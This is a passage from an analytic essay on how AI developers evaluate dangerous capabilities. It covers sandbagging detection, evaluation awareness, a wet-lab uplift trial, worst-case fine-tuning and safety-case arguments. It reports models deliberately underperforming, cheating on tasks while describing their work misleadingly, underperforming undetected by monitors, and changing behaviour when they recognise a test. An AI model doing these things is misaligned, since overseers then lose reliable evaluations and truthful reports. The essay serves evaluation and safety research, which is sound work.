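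In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere tested whether evaluators can detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. One team trained some models to underperform and left others alone, and another team tried to tell them apart. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models' full ability, whereas prompting did not reliably restore it. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform. A higher score after training is therefore ambiguous, as in relearning tests on unlearned models, and evaluators need the same sort of baseline to interpret it.

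But this ambiguity matters less for an inability claim, because a person who wants to misuse a model and has the access to train it doesn't care whether training uncovered an ability or taught it. The more serious limitation is that researchers planted the hidden abilities in both studies. The recovery rate for planted abilities estimates $e$ only if a model that underperforms without researchers having caused it responds to training in the same way.

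Models have become better at recognizing tests. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators with tools for reading the model's internal state concluded that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

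In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models on a task that they could complete by cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measured misbehavior rather than capability, and a model that notices a capability test might just as well try harder as underperform.

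OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This doesn't show that Astra underperformed in its real capability tests, where nobody was pushing it to. But it does make a low score on those tests less trustworthy, because the monitors might not have detected deliberate underperformance.

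Graders have trouble with such models too. When peralice's grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the flags at first looked like false alarms because the model's description of its work sounded honest, but the description didn't match the code. A grader that relied on the model's explanations would have passed those solutions.

### From benchmark scores to laboratory work

Even with a perfect grader and a model performing at its full ability, success on a benchmark may be weak evidence that the model helps anyone do harm. The best evidence comes from biology. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether o3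 and its competitors could help beginners in a real laboratory.

A randomized trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the models' usual safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus, with a harmless virus as the product. They got no instructions beyond the goals. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

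The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI access managed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these figures. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Here are their median forecasts, along with the rates that the trial's designers had assumed when choosing its size:

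| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters knew what the models could do on paper and expected AI access to roughly double the success rate. The virologists' forecasts had the largest absolute error, mainly because they greatly overestimated how well beginners would do.

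When a trial finds no difference, as when a detector flags nothing, we need to know how large an effect it could have missed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true success rate is the observed 6.6%, the upper end corresponds to a success rate of 17% with AI. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence against the increase from 18.8% to 40.4% that its designers had in mind, but weak evidence against a smaller increase.

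There were also signs that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis designed after the fact, and estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

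On computer-based tasks, similar models made a much bigger difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison. This study is weaker than the laboratory trial because it randomly assigned only 47 of its 57 participants, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI. Still, the lowest plausible effect on the computer tasks is about as large as the highest plausible effect on a laboratory task. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it suggests that models help beginners much more with answering questions about laboratory work than with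 doing it.

The models working alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not using the models' full capability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### What the trial does and doesn't undermine

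A developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability uses benchmarks in only one direction, to infer inability from a low score. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the proxy task has to be *necessary* for the dangerous one, so that a model that fails the proxy can't succeed at the real task. The laboratory trial shows that success on benchmarks is not *sufficient* for a large effect on beginners. This makes a high score less alarming, but it has no bearing on whether a low score is reassuring.

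Low scores have become rare. METR says that companies could once rely on models doing worse than experts on biology benchmarks to help rule out risks, but models now outperform experts on most of them. A developer can't infer from a high score that a model is either dangerous or safe.

A model that does badly on specialist questions might still help a beginner a great deal by finding the right instructional video or keeping track of a long protocol. A developer who tested only the specialist questions would then get a falsely reassuring result.

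The trial's result is also specific to the models of mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations from the DNA assembly task. Of the 77 people with AI access, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

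So the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). Even 41% may be too high for the average participant, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. However, the correction changes the explanation for the trial's result. Choosing the materials was a purely computational step, and the models often gave wrong advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. If poor manual skill had been the only obstacle, better models might not have helped much, but better advice could let more people reach the hands-on part.

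Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted a success rate of 7% for people with AI access in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but they made those predictions before the reanalysis came out.

METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to validate the benchmarks that companies run on each new model in between. This is trial-level validation in the medical sense. At two trials a year, with one effect from each, collecting the 30 pairs of effects would take 15 years, and 30 pairs still give a rather wide interval for a correlation. Testing several models in each trial would speed this up, and METR says that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for one of the leading biology benchmarks,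 but it took a team of four more than a year.

Laboratory success is also a surrogate. The trial's organizers supplied the equipment and materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold effect in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. These estimates are only informed opinion, since nobody can run a trial with outbreaks as the outcome.

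### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A company that plans to publish a model's weights can test a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability more directly, by training the model to be as dangerous as possible and then measuring the result. This is a challenge test, like stopping HIV treatment to see whether the virus returns.

In 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then ran dangerous-capability evaluations on it. Eric Wallace and colleagues report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already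 available.

This is much better evidence than the unmodified model's score, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same kind of training. It accounts for hidden or undeveloped ability, at least as far as OpenAI could bring it out with its budget and skill in 2025. But the evaluations were still proxy tasks, so the study adds no evidence about how scores relate to harm.

The laboratory trial can't fill the gap on its own. The participants could use o3, and AI access made no clear difference to their success. Even if gpt-oss is weaker than o3 after hostile training, concluding that it would help beginners no more than o3 did requires assuming that models which rank lower on benchmarks also help people less. A single trial can't establish that. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, because models, tools and users' skills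 will all improve.

The comparison with other open models supports the claim that publication adds little to what people can already get. That can be a good reason to publish even a fairly capable model, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The same reasoning could also justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

### The inability argument

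A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind argues that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it. Written out in full, it needs these premises:

1. The evaluators have considered every important way in which people with a stated level of access, skill and budget could use the model to cause the harm.
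2. In each of these cases, the model would have to be able to do the proxy tasks.
3. The evaluators drew out at least as much ability as those people could.
4. The grader would have recognized success.
5. The model stayed below a threshold fixed in advance.

A benchmark score directly supports only the fifth premise. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the other premises, and to halt development if they can't. They think the first three may be justifiable for misuse by people, but see no current way to justify the second and third for a system that acts on its own. Such a system might find a route to harm that requires none of the tested skills. A developer also needs to leave a margin, since people may build better tools around a model months after its release.

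Public benchmarks give little support to the first premise. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known, predefined risks and only 34% explicitly state which risks they cover. In 79%, the main or only result is the share of cases passed or failed, which counts a minor failure the same as a catastrophic one.

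Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, as predicting that inability arguments would fail within a year. They have now failed for some capabilities. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic no longer argues that its best models are unable to help make known biological weapons, and claims inability only for the higher level, CB-2.

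In such cases, a developer can still argue that its safeguards will stop people from using a capability that the model has. Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development in these cases, which would be right if inability were the only possible ground for safety. The safeguards argument needs different evidence from a claim of inability, and it works only while the developer controls access to the model.

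### When suppression is enough

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. The weights contain the same knowledge, but a member of the public can't get the same things from Fable that a vetted laboratory can get from Mythos. It seems reasonable to object that a company in this position doesn't need to remove a capability if nobody outside can reach it.

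For a closed service, this objection is largely right. The true endpoint is then what a user can get through the whole system, including its filters and the people who respond to alerts. Monitoring changes that endpoint a lot because it limits the number of attempts. Suppose that each attempt to get around the safeguards has a 0.3% chance of success. A user with 1,000 free attempts would succeed with a probability of about 95%. Now suppose that each attempt also has a 5% chance of getting the user banned. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

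$$\frac{0.003}{0.003 + 0.05} \approx 6\%.$$

The company still has to stop people from coming back, since someone with ten accounts would have a 44% chance of succeeding. It also has to catch attempts that look like ordinary use. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but a user who finds one reliable method can repeat it. Anthropic's system card reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5.1. This is another result of zero, and its strength as evidence depends on how hard people looked.

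A company that offers a model as a monitored service can also correct mistakes, and METR's plan to run trials between releases depends on this. If a trial finds that a closed model helps attackers more than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. METR says the plan does not work for releases that nobody can take back.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the service without seeing its weights. This changes the endpoint from $T_{\text{prompt}}$ to something like $T_{\text{train}}$. The company can screen the training data for hazardous content, but that wouldn't be enough, because training on a handful of harmless texts can revive suppressed knowledge. It would also need to rerun its capability tests and filters on each customer's version.

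Once the weights are public, users can remove the filters, ignore the company's rules and make unlimited attempts in private. Suppression then protects only against people who won't bother to undo it, so the developer needs evidence about $T_{\text{train}}$ with a generous budget. The same is true if someone steals the weights of a closed model. A company that relies on suppression therefore also relies on its computer security, and its safety case should include an argument that the people it worries about can't take the weights. That may be easy to show for amateurs but is much harder for a government's intelligence service, although such an attacker may also need the model's help less.

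As a precaution, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators more access than users will have. If evaluators can't get a dangerous result from a version that never learned to refuse, even when they're allowed to fine-tune it, then a member of the public who can only type prompts probably can't either. The public might still get one if the finished service includes web search or other tools that the evaluators didn't have. A company that tested its model only through the monitored service can't reuse the result if it later publishes the weights, because people with the weights will have more access than the evaluators had.
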